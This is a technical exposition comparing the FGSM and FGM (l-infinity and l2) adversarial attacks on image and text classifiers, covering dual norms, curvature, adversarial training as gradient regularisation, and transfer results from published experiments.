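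Normalising cannot help when a gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, because zero has no direction to rescale and no sign. Croce and Hein demonstrated this with a CIFAR-10 model designed to be robust. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, so even a 100-step attack within an l-infinity budget of 0.031 was ineffective. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before the softmax, which does not change its predicted labels, restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

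The length of a raw step also depends on how the software computes the loss. Programs usually average the loss over a batch of images, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images in the batch. An image attacked in a batch of 100 then gets a raw step one hundredth as long as it would get alone.

Changing the loss can also rescale the gradient without changing its direction. Liu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss in their untargeted attacks with log(1 − p_y), which also rises as the correct label becomes less probable. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y/(1 − p_y), which is 99 when p_y is 0.99. This would make a raw gradient step 99 times as long, but apart from rounding it would not change the FGSM or FGM step.

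The raw step can still work on some models. Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of 'Sign' and 'Direction' of Gradient*, tested it with the same values of ε as FGSM. On a ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs, a raw step with ε = 0.05 cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83.4% to 4.0%. On AlexNet, a raw step with ε = 0.3 cut MNIST accuracy only from 98.2% to 95.2%, while FGSM cut it to 7.3%. Increasing the multiplier ε helped only modestly against AlexNet on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 63.5% to 42.7% at ε = 0.05 and to 26.4% at ε = 0.3, as one would expect if many images had gradients too short for any of these multipliers.

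Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the unsigned attack has the advantage of being imperceptible. Their comparison can't establish this, because the same ε gives the two attacks perturbations of different sizes. The unsigned noise may have been harder to see simply because there was less of it.

### Perturbing word embeddings

The best-known early use of the l2 rule was in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016), which applied adversarial and virtual adversarial training to text classifiers. The network converts each word into an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and passes the embeddings in order to an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one element at a time. Because words can't change by a small amount, Miyato et al. joined all the embeddings of a text into one long vector s and perturbed that.

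Adversarial training and virtual adversarial training both used the FGM formula, as in the digit experiments. Adversarial training took the gradient of the loss with respect to s, and virtual adversarial training took the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to s.

The network learns its own embeddings, so with a fixed ε it could make them so large that a perturbation of length ε no longer mattered. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in 2014 when they perturbed hidden units with no upper limit on their activations, and the network responded by making the activations very large. To stop the embeddings from growing in this way, the text classifier normalises them by subtracting the mean over the vocabulary and dividing by the standard deviation, with each word weighted by its frequency. This fixes the scale of the input and is separate from normalising the gradient, which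 fixes the length of the step.

The main test used IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 25,000 labelled training reviews, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 for testing. An ε of 5 worked well for both methods. The average review has 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, so an ε of 5 gives an RMSD of about 0.02, or 2% of the standard deviation of the normalised embeddings. The budget covers the whole text, so word embeddings change less on average in a long review than in a short one.

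| Training method | IMDB test error |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline without embedding normalisation | 7.33% |
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Both adversarial methods together | 6.09% |

All these networks had the same language-model pretraining and used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the embeddings during training. Normalising the embeddings did not lower the error by itself. The random-noise rows are the control for the direction of the perturbation. On labelled reviews, noise lowered the baseline error by 0.19 percentage points and adversarial perturbations by 1.18. With unlabelled reviews added, noise lowered it by 0.61 and virtual adversarial perturbations by 1.48. So unlabelled data accounts for some of the best result, but more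 than half of the improvement depends on choosing the direction.

The embeddings also changed. In the baseline network, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", as one might expect from language-model pretraining, since the two words fit the same sentences. "Bad" fell to 19th after adversarial training and to 21st after virtual adversarial training, so a small perturbation could no longer turn one word into something close to its opposite.

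Virtual adversarial training did not help on every dataset. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of review snippets, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while adversarial training lowered it to 16.8% and the two methods together lowered it to 16.6%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the 7.9 million unlabelled reviews had overwhelmed the labelled data, which consisted of only 9,596 snippets averaging 20 words.

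These error rates are for unaltered text, so they don't measure resistance to attack. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method "exclusively" as a regulariser, because a perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no word and an attacker who submits text presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They didn't test a sign step either, so the results support using the gradient's direction over random noise, but they don't show whether FGM works better than FGSM.

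### What "FGM" refers to

The l2 rule had several names within about two years. Kurakin and colleagues called it "Fast grad. L2" and credited it to Miyato's 2015 paper, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) adopted their names for the l2 and l-infinity versions. Liu and colleagues used the name "fast gradient" (FG) and divided by a norm they didn't specify, though it was probably l2 because they reported distances as RMSD.

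In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues gave the l2 formula under the name "fast gradient method" (FGM). They called it a generalisation of FGSM, but "counterpart" would be more accurate, because no choice of ε turns the l2 formula into the sign formula for every input.

Other authors use "FGM" differently. In Agarwal and colleagues' paper, it stands for "fast gradient magnitude" and means the raw step. Some papers and software use "fast gradient method" for the whole family, with the norm as a setting, so FGSM is the l-infinity case of FGM. The older name, FGSM, isn't always used consistently either. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, gives a formula for the "fast gradient sign method" with no sign function.

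The formula is a safer guide to the normalisation than the name. If g is not normalised, ε only scales it and does not limit the size of the perturbation. If g is divided by its norm, ε is the size of the perturbation in that norm. Below, FGM always means the l2 rule, x + ε g/‖g‖2.

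## How each norm budget determines its update rule

FGSM and FGM are exact solutions of the same small optimisation problem under two different budgets. The attacker has the input gradient g. Since the linearised loss predicts a rise of g·δ, the attacker wants the perturbation that solves:

maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

The subscript p in ‖δ‖p specifies the norm, defined for p ≥ 1 as (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Setting p = 1 gives the l1 norm and p = 2 gives the l2 norm. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value dominates the sum and the result approaches the l-infinity norm, so FGSM's l-infinity budget corresponds to p = ∞.

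The example gradient g = (5, −3, 1, −1) shows how the solutions differ. Its l1 norm is 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 10, and its l2 norm is √(25 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 6.

### The l-infinity and l2 solutions

The dot product g·δ is a sum of terms gᵢδᵢ, one for each input value. An l-infinity budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. As with the linear unit, the best δᵢ is ε sign(gᵢ), which contributes ε|gᵢ| to the sum. Together these changes form the FGSM step, and their total gain is ε‖g‖₁. Where gᵢ is zero, δᵢ has no effect on the sum, and FGSM leaves that input value unchanged because sign(0) is 0.

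With ε = 0.1, the perturbation in the example is δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Its l2 norm is 0.2, and the linearised gain is 1.0.

Under an l2 budget, a larger change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that g·δ is at most ‖g‖2‖δ‖2, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as g. No perturbation of length ε can therefore make g·δ larger than ε‖g‖2, and the FGM step, εg/‖g‖2, reaches this maximum.

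With an l2 budget of 0.2, FGM gives δ = (0.167, −0.1, 0.033, −0.033) and a gain of 1.2. This is 20% more than FGSM gains with a perturbation of the same length, and the ratio of the two gains, 0.83, is the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g). But FGM changes the first value by 0.167, which exceeds an l-infinity budget of 0.1. Scaling the step down to fit that budget gives (0.1, −0.06, 0.02, −0.02), which gains only 0.72, compared with 1.0 for FGSM.

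### One formula for every norm

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem for all values of p at once:

δ = ε sign(g) (|g| / ‖g‖p\*)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/p\* = 1

The sign, absolute value and power apply to each entry separately. The dual exponent p\* is 1 when p = ∞, 2 when p = 2, and ∞ when p = 1.

Their derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier. The best perturbation uses the whole budget, since otherwise the attacker could scale it up and increase the loss further. Changing value i slightly more increases the linearized loss by |gᵢ| per unit and uses up budget at a rate proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1). At the best perturbation, the ratio of these two rates must be the same for every value, or the attacker could gain by moving some budget from one value to another. So |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Dividing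 |gᵢ| by ‖g‖p\* before taking the power, then multiplying the result by ε, gives the perturbation a norm of exactly ε.

When p = 2, the exponent 1/(p−1) is 1 and the formula becomes FGM. As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0. Any non-zero number to the power 0 is 1, so only the signs remain and the formula becomes FGSM. For values of p in between, the update falls between the two. With p = 4, the first value in the example moves 1.7 times as far as the last, compared with 5 times under FGM and equally far under FGSM.

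As p falls to 1, the exponent goes to infinity and ‖g‖p\* becomes the largest absolute entry of g. Every smaller entry has a ratio below 1, which the exponent drives to zero. The whole budget then goes to the value with the largest absolute gradient, giving (ε, 0, 0, 0) in the example and a gain of 5ε. Under the l1 norm, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget whichever value it is applied to, so the attacker gains most by changing the value with the largest absolute gradient.

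Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) show in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that when several entries tie for largest, the limit splits the budget equally among them. Any other split among those entries would give the same gain.

Lyu and colleagues misprinted their explicit rule for p = 1. It leaves out both the absolute value and the sign, so it adds ε to the entry with the largest positive gradient. For g = (−5, 3, −1, 1), it would raise the second entry and gain 3ε, whereas lowering the first would gain 5ε. Some attack software also implements p = 1 incorrectly.

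The next table shows the linearised gain for each of the three directions, scaled to fit each of three budgets. The budgets are the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms of the same FGSM perturbation. They match a rule that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proposed for comparing norms, which multiplies the l-infinity budget by d^(1/p) to get the budget for norm p.

| Direction of the step | l-infinity budget 0.1 | l2 budget 0.2 | l1 budget 0.4 |
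| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sign(g), as in FGSM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| g, as in FGM | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Largest entry of g only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

### Dual norms and the smallest sufficient step

The best gains in the table are 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. They equal the budget multiplied by the l1 norm of g (10), the l2 norm (6) and the l-infinity norm (5), respectively. In each case, the norm applied to g is the dual of the norm that limits δ. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) defines the dual norm of g as the largest size g·δ can reach when δ has a norm of at most 1. The l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the general result that the best linearised gain is ε‖g‖p\*.

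The dual norms 10, 6 and 5 measure how sensitive the loss is to one unit of each budget. They can't be used to rank the attacks by strength, because an ε of 0.1 allows different amounts of change under each norm.

The same reasoning also gives the smallest perturbation that achieves a linearised gain of c. By Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other norms, g·δ is at most ‖g‖p\*‖δ‖p. Any perturbation that gains c must therefore have a p-norm of at least c/‖g‖p\*, and the general formula's step that gains c has exactly this size.

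To reach a gain of 1.2 in the example, FGSM has to change every value by 0.12, which gives an l-infinity norm of 0.12 and an l2 norm of 0.24. FGM reaches the same gain with a smaller l2 norm of 0.2 but a larger l-infinity norm of 0.167.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) based an attack, *DeepFool*, on this reversed problem, using class scores instead of the loss. For each wrong class, DeepFool divides the gap between that class's score and the predicted class's score by the dual norm of the gap's gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary with that class. It then steps to the nearest boundary. If the label has not changed, it computes new gradients and steps again.

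The nearest boundary can depend on the norm. Suppose two wrong classes both trail the predicted class by 1, and the gradients of the gaps are (5, −3, 1, −1) and (6.5, 0, 0, 0), ignoring their overall sign. In l-infinity, the distances to the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.154, so the attack moves toward the first class. In l2, they are 0.167 and 0.154, so it moves toward the second.

Ideally, an attacker would change the label while staying within the budget. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, point out that, under the linear approximation, this is impossible when the score gap exceeds ε times the dual norm of its gradient. The attacker must then either keep to the budget, as FGSM and FGM do, which may leave the label unchanged, or exceed it to change the label, which may require a visible perturbation. Both solutions point in the same direction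 and differ only in length.

The paper's printed formula for the smallest perturbation mistakenly raises the dual norm in the denominator to the power p\* − 1 instead of p\*. This error multiplies the step's length by the dual norm. For a gain of 1.2 in the example, the printed l2 formula gives a step of length 1.2 instead of 0.2.

### The best perturbation as a penalty in training

Adversarial training lowers the loss at x + δ instead of at x. If δ is the best perturbation under the linear approximation, the quantity that training lowers is approximately:

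J(x, y) + ε‖g‖p\*

Training on FGSM examples therefore acts like ordinary training with a penalty on the l1 norm of the input gradient. With FGM examples, the penalty is on the l2 norm instead. Lyu and colleagues called the whole family gradient regularisation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that the penalty's weight falls to ε/2 if half the training loss comes from clean inputs. They also note that the l2 penalty is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

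The penalty also helps explain why training can treat each perturbation as a constant. A small change in the weights changes g, and therefore the best δ. But because δ already maximises g·δ, adjusting it slightly within the budget does not change the gain to first order. The derivative of δ with respect to the weights, which made the scaled gradient seem attractive in 2014, therefore adds nothing to the training gradient under the linear approximation.

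Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the correspondence by training CIFAR-10 networks with each penalty and with the matching attack. The two methods gave nearly the same gradient sizes, vulnerability and accuracy at each ε. The choice between l1 and l2 also made little difference once they rescaled the budgets by d^(1/p). The l1 and l2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional across their networks, so lowering one lowered the other.

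In linear models, the gradient penalty becomes a penalty on the weights. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) shows that, apart from a higher-order term, training a linear regression against l-infinity perturbations adds a penalty that depends on the l1 norm of its weights.

For logistic regression, the exact worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖1 − margin)). This resembles l1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖1 to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the adversarial term is inside the loss, so its effect fades as the model becomes confident, while the effect of weight decay does not. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave them good results. When they applied weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and training error stayed above 5%.

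The gradient penalty also shrinks as a network becomes more confident, so the network can lower it just by scaling up its scores, without becoming more robust.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran a more demanding test in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained an ImageNet classifier with an l1 gradient penalty, using only clean images. The classifier was a Swin Transformer, an image network with smooth activation functions. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 51.6% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for a network trained on three-step adversarial examples and 0% for an ordinary one. Training with the penalty took 63% as much computing time as adversarial training. At budgets of 2/255 and 1/255, where a linear approximation should be more accurate, the gap between the two methods shrank to 1.2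 and 0.4 percentage points.

The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU units. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced these with smooth units, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. This is probably because a penalty on slopes trains a network partly through how its slopes change, and the slope of a ReLU changes only by jumping from 0 to 1.

Researchers still use this expansion to study trade-offs between different kinds of robustness. According to *TaFD* (2026), a classifier can resist colour changes to first order only if its gradient has no component in the directions that change colour. Separating the classes using only the remaining directions requires a gradient with a larger dual norm, which makes the classifier more vulnerable to ordinary perturbations.

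### Why Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2

Lyu and colleagues recommended the l2 version for training because the l1 penalty, which comes from FGSM, treats some directions differently from others. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but their l1 norms are 5 and 7. They thought this could hurt performance, especially on data preprocessed to vary equally in every direction. They disliked the l1 budget (p = 1) even more because its penalty depends only on the largest entry of the gradient.

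They also argued that, for p = 2, an approximate second-order term in the loss resembles the one from training with Gaussian noise, a well-established regulariser.

The experimental support for the l2 rule is thin. On MNIST, a maxout network trained with it had a test error of 0.78%, compared with 0.84% for the earlier FGSM result. But Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that a different architecture and stopping rule had since lowered the FGSM error to 0.78% too. With convolutional networks, the errors were 0.39% for l2 and 0.41% for FGSM, a difference of two images in 10,000. Miyato and colleagues' digit experiments also slightly favoured l2. All these figures are for unaltered test images. For resistance to attack, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found almost no difference between the norms.

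### Where the linear approximation fails

Everything so far relies on the linearised loss. A closer approximation to the rise in the loss is g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Doubling the perturbation doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so curvature matters more as the budget grows.

Suppose the loss in the four-value example has a second derivative of −40 with respect to the first value, and all other second derivatives are zero. The true rise is then g·δ − 20δ₁². The table compares this rise with the linear prediction for perturbations of three sizes.

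| l2 norm of δ | FGSM, predicted | FGSM, true | FGM, predicted | FGM, true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.12 | 0.114 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 2.4 | 0.18 |

At the smallest size, both predictions are nearly right and FGM gains more, as expected from the theory. At 0.2, FGM gains less than FGSM even though the l2 norms are equal, because increasing the first value raises the loss only up to a change of 0.125 and FGM changes it by 0.167. At 0.4, FGM overshoots so far that it loses most of its gain. The example is contrived to reduce FGM's gain, and curvature in another direction could reduce FGSM's more. But it shows that FGM is guaranteed to be the best l2 step only for the linearised loss.

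Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, describe the best l2 perturbation δ when the loss is curved. Like FGM's perturbation, it has length ε, but it points along the gradient at x + δ instead of the gradient at x. In the example, with a budget of 0.2, this perturbation is approximately (0.086, −0.163, 0.054, −0.054) and raises the loss by 0.88. The attacker can't compute it directly, because finding the gradient at x + δ requires knowing δ, but iterative attacks can approach it by recomputing the gradient after each step. A single FGM step is the solution if the gradient points in the same direction at both ends of the step. In the example the direction changes, with the gradient's first entry going from 5 to −1.67.

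Lyu and colleagues' second-order analysis can't reveal an overshoot, because it approximates H in a way that turns the second-order term into ½(g·δ)², which is never negative. The linear prediction can overshoot only if the classifier's scores curve or bend as the input changes. If the scores are linear in the input, it can't overshoot, because the cross-entropy loss only curves upwards. In the earlier two-input example, the true rise was larger than predicted.

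Upward curvature also makes the linear estimate of the smallest sufficient perturbation too large. If the loss in the four-value example had a second derivative of 40 along the direction of g, a step of 0.137, rather than 0.2, would be enough to raise the loss by 1.2. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved bounds relating curvature to the size of this perturbation and measured the curvature of real networks. The second derivatives of a ReLU network's scores are zero inside each linear piece, so the researchers measured how much the gradient changed over a short but finite distance.

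On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the direction of greatest curvature was partly aligned with the gradient. The average cosine between them was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. FGM therefore moves in a direction affected by curvature. Under an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the network kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but only 0.2% against a 20-step attack. After further training on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature, it kept 61.0% against FGSM and 56.9% against the 20-step attack.

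In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measured the error of the linear prediction by searching within the budget, for each image, for the perturbation with the largest gap between the true and linearised losses. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the gap was around 10 for CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step or two-step attacks, and around 0.1 for networks trained on attacks with four or more steps. A rise of 10 in the loss would reduce a probability of 0.5 to about 0.00002.

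## Why the l2 step gives smaller average perturbations

For the same increase in the linearised loss, an FGM step usually has a smaller l2 norm than an FGSM step, and never a larger one. The difference depends on how much the gradient's entries vary in magnitude.

### The ratio of the two lengths

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the linearised loss by c. FGSM gains ε‖g‖1, so it needs ε = c/‖g‖1. Its step changes all d values by ε and therefore has an l2 norm of ε√d, or c√d/‖g‖1. FGM gains ε‖g‖2, so it needs an l2 norm of only c/‖g‖2. Dividing the second norm by the first cancels c:

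(l2 norm of the FGM step) / (l2 norm of the FGSM step) = ‖g‖1 / (√d ‖g‖2)

For the earlier gradient (5, −3, 1, −1), the ratio is 10/(2 × 6) = 0.83. This matches 0.2/0.24, the ratio of the l2 norms that the two methods needed for a gain of 1.2.

The ratio is also the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g), because the dot product of these two vectors is ‖g‖1 and their lengths are ‖g‖2 and √d. An FGSM step has a component along g and a component perpendicular to it. Both contribute to the l2 norm, but only the component along g raises the linearised loss. The FGM step with the same gain has only the component along g.

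The ratio is also the average absolute entry of g divided by the root mean square entry. It equals 1 when all entries have the same size and falls as they become more unequal. For entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the average absolute value is √(2/π) and the root mean square is 1, so the ratio is about 0.80. If 1% of the entries have size 1 and the rest are close to zero, the average is about 0.01 and the root mean square is about √0.01 = 0.1, so the ratio is about 0.1.

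| Entries of g | FGM's l2 norm relative to FGSM's, at equal gain | FGM's gain relative to FGSM's, at equal l2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same size | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Equal in 1% of values, near zero elsewhere | 0.10 | 10 |
| One large entry among 150,528, near zero elsewhere | 0.0026 | 388 |

The ratios in the last two rows depend on the small gradient entries not being exactly zero. If they were, FGSM would leave those values unchanged and both ratios would be 1. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that exact zeros are rare in real gradients, so FGSM normally moves almost every value by the full ε, however little the loss depends on it.

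It is less clear where real input gradients fall in this table. In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied the square of the same ratio, which they called "density", to learn when a network can train well using only the signs of its weight gradients. They tracked the density while training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found the gradients were dense, meaning no small group of entries dominated. But these were weight gradients, and input gradients might not have the same shape.

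Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the l1 and l2 norms of input gradients were nearly proportional. This is indirect evidence that the ratio between the norms varied little from one CIFAR-10 network to another, but it does not establish the value of the ratio.

### A test on logistic regression

The reduction in distortion is easiest to see in a linear model, where the linearised loss correctly predicts which way to move at any distance. Galloway and colleagues compared an unsigned attack with FGSM on the weight-decayed classifier of 3s and 7s described earlier. FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused 59.1% error with an average l2 distortion of 4.57%, while the unsigned attack caused 58.9% error with a distortion of 4.00%. The unsigned attack therefore fooled the classifier on only about four fewer images, with an eighth less distortion. Galloway and colleagues don't specify what the distortions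 are percentages of, but the relative reduction doesn't depend on the unit.

The unsigned attack was a hybrid of the two methods. Galloway and colleagues divided the gradient by its l2 norm, multiplied it by 100, and then clipped every entry to between −0.25 and 0.25. A gradient of length 1 with 784 entries has a root mean square entry of 0.036. After multiplication by 100, any entry above 0.0025 in magnitude reaches the limit. The attack therefore changes a pixel by the full 0.25, as FGSM does, unless the pixel's gradient is below about 7% of the root mean square.

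The experiment shows where FGSM wastes distortion, though it doesn't measure how much pure FGM would reduce it. The same researchers looked at the perturbation pictured in the original FGSM paper and noticed a noisy border about three to five pixels wide. The weights there are close to zero but not exactly zero, so FGSM changes those pixels as much as the ones that distinguish a 3 from a 7. Changing the border pixels less would barely lower the classifier's error rate.

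### Converting an l-infinity budget into an l2 budget

Any comparison of the two methods in l2 needs matched budgets. Without clipping, an FGSM step with no zero entries has an l2 norm of exactly ε√d, so the matching l2 budget for FGM is ε√d. The table shows the conversion for several common cases, with pixels on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Input | Values, d | FGSM's ε | Matching ε for FGM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
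| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 3/255 | 4.56 |
| 299 by 299 colour photograph | 268,203 | 16/255 | 32.5 |

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) makes the third conversion, rounds the answer to 5, and calls it a worst-case l2 norm. It is a worst case because an l-infinity budget also permits smaller changes. An iterative attack may change some values by less than the limit, whereas a single sign step normally changes every value by the full amount.

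The conversion is the p = 2 case of the d^(1/p) rule that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proposed. They show that the rule also preserves the average signal-to-noise ratio (the l2 norm of the image divided by the l2 norm of the perturbation) across norms and image sizes.

Even with matched budgets, the l2 budget allows more perturbations. The l2 ball of radius ε√d contains the whole l-infinity box and touches it at the corners, so FGM's budget allows every perturbation that FGSM's does. An attacker that always found the best perturbation within its budget would therefore do at least as well under the l2 budget, even on a strongly curved loss. FGM has no such guarantee, because it chooses its one perturbation using the linear approximation.

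### When an average says nothing about the method

An unclipped FGM step has an l2 norm of ε, and an unclipped FGSM step has an l2 norm of ε√d, where d is the input dimension. The experimenter's choice of ε therefore fixes the average norm over a test set. If both methods use the same ε, FGM's perturbations will be smaller by a factor of √d, regardless of which method's direction is more efficient.

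The experiments in Kurakin and colleagues' first appendix probably have this problem. By the earlier calculation from their printed formula, an ε of 16 gives the l2 step an RMSD of only about 0.03 grey levels, compared with 16 for FGSM. If the gradient's entries were roughly Gaussian, even the most-changed pixel would change by only about 0.15 grey levels. Matching FGSM's RMSD would have required an ε of about 8,286. Kurakin and colleagues don't report the size of their l2 perturbations, and their code may have scaled them differently.

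The "Fast grad. L2" row in Kurakin and colleagues' table gives accuracies for a network trained on l2 examples, so it does not measure how well FGM works as an attack. They tested most of the networks with FGSM, but for those trained with the two unsigned methods, including this one, they used a sign step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

On that test, the network trained on l2 examples had 44.0% accuracy at ε = 2 and 22.5% at ε = 16. The nearest comparable figures in the paper's main results are 30.8% and 29.5%, for an ordinary network. The l2 network's better result at ε = 2 is surprising if the training perturbations really were as small as 0.03 grey levels. The code might not have followed the formula, or the difference might come from the length of training, since the l2 network was evaluated after 90,000 steps and the main experiments ran for about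 150,000. Either way, we can't tell from this row how l2 examples would perform in training if they were the same size as FGSM's.

The average perturbation size is informative when the experimenter searches separately for the smallest step that takes each input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with weights (5, −3, 1, −1) and two inputs with margins of 1 and 3, FGM reaches the boundary with perturbations of l2 norm 0.167 and 0.5, an average of 0.33. FGSM reaches it with perturbations of l2 norm 0.2 and 0.6, an average of 0.4. The ratio of the averages is 0.83, which equals the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and its sign vector.

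In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so the ratio does too. Images that need large perturbations also count for more in the average. For some images, the label may never change along one of the two directions. If the experimenter drops those images for one method and keeps them for the other, the method that fails more often can have the smaller average.

### The shortest perturbations that transfer

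Liu and colleagues ran a search of this kind for perturbations that transfer between networks. They used 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed the gradient g on VGG-16 and moved the image along either g or sign(g), raising the multiplier by 0.1 at a time. They recorded the smallest RMSD at which both VGG-16 and a second network, ResNet-152, misclassified the image.

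They avoided a binary search because an image that transfers at one distance may not transfer at a slightly greater one. For one photograph, ResNet-152 alternated between right and wrong labels as the distance increased, and the distances at which the image transferred formed four separate intervals.

Every image had a transferable version with an RMSD below 80.91 along the gradient and below 86.56 along its sign, a difference of 7%. These are maxima, so each depends on the single hardest photograph for that method and is weak evidence about typical images. Liu and colleagues also plotted the full distributions, marking the median and the 90% point on each, and concluded that the gradient direction produces transferable examples at a smaller RMSD.

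They suggested that FGM gives smaller average perturbations because it minimises the l2 norm of the distortion, to which RMSD is proportional, while FGSM minimises the l-infinity norm. Comparing the methods by RMSD therefore favours FGM, whereas comparing them by the l-infinity norm would have favoured FGSM.

The explanation holds for VGG-16, which supplied the gradient g, but not necessarily for ResNet-152. Let h be ResNet-152's gradient. If both steps have l2 norm r, FGM raises ResNet-152's linearised loss by r(h·g)/‖g‖2 and FGSM raises it by r(h·sign(g))/√d, and either increase can be the larger one.

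If h is a multiple of g plus a remainder unrelated to sign(g), the ratio derived above still holds and FGM keeps its advantage. But the gradients of two networks might have the same signs in many small entries and differ in which few entries are large. FGSM would then transfer better, because FGM would put most of its length into the entries where the gradients differ. Liu and colleagues measured an average cosine of only 0.02 between the VGG-16 and ResNet-152 gradients, so these were nearly orthogonal on average.

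An RMSD of 80 is nearly a third of the pixel range, and a gradient computed at the original image poorly predicts how the loss changes that far away. The measured reduction in perturbation size may therefore be due as much to the shape of the decision regions as to the angle between g and sign(g).

### Transfer at equal l2 norms

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods by fixing the l2 norm and counting successes instead of searching. With an RMSD of about 23, they attacked each of the five networks and tested the images on the other four. Over these 20 pairs, the target networks' accuracy averaged 17.6% against FGM and 26.5% against FGSM. FGM did better in 19 pairs and tied in the other. It also did better under a stricter test, which counts an attack as a success only if the correct label is not among the target's five most probable classes. On that test, accuracy averaged 36% against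 FGM and 49% against FGSM.

FGM's images had a slightly larger RMSD, by at most 3%, which seems too small a difference to explain a gap of nine percentage points. The same networks were still 67% to 86% accurate on images with Gaussian noise at an RMSD of 23.6, so both methods were far more effective than random noise.

The gap between FGM and FGSM nearly closed when Liu and colleagues computed the gradient on four networks at once and tested on the fifth. At an RMSD of about 17, the fifth network's average accuracy was 20.6% against FGM and 22.4% against FGSM, a difference of nine images out of 500. They don't discuss this result. Combining networks may average out large gradient entries that are specific to one network. The gradient would then be more even, and FGM would have less of an advantage.

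Dong and colleagues provide a larger comparison, although they reported the results mainly as baselines for their own momentum attack. They ran FGSM with ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. In a separate appendix, they ran FGM with an l2 budget of 16√N, where N is the number of input values, which is the l2 norm of a change of 16 to every value. The setups otherwise match and use the same seven ImageNet networks. Four of these had ordinary training, and three had ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other networks to the training data.

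The first three rows of the table show average results for attacks on a single network. The last three show results for attacks on six equally weighted networks at once, tested on the seventh.

| Network tested | FGSM success | FGM success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network that supplied the gradient | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| Other networks with ordinary training | 28.6% | 42.5% |
| Networks with ensemble adversarial training | 10.6% | 33.3% |
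| Held out: Inc-v3ens3 | 15.4% | 35.4% |
| Held out: Inc-v3ens4 | 15.0% | 37.5% |
| Held out: IncRes-v2ens | 6.4% | 32.4% |

All three held-out networks had ensemble adversarial training. The last row of the l2 table labels its one-step attack "FGSM", apparently by mistake, since the whole table covers l2 attacks.

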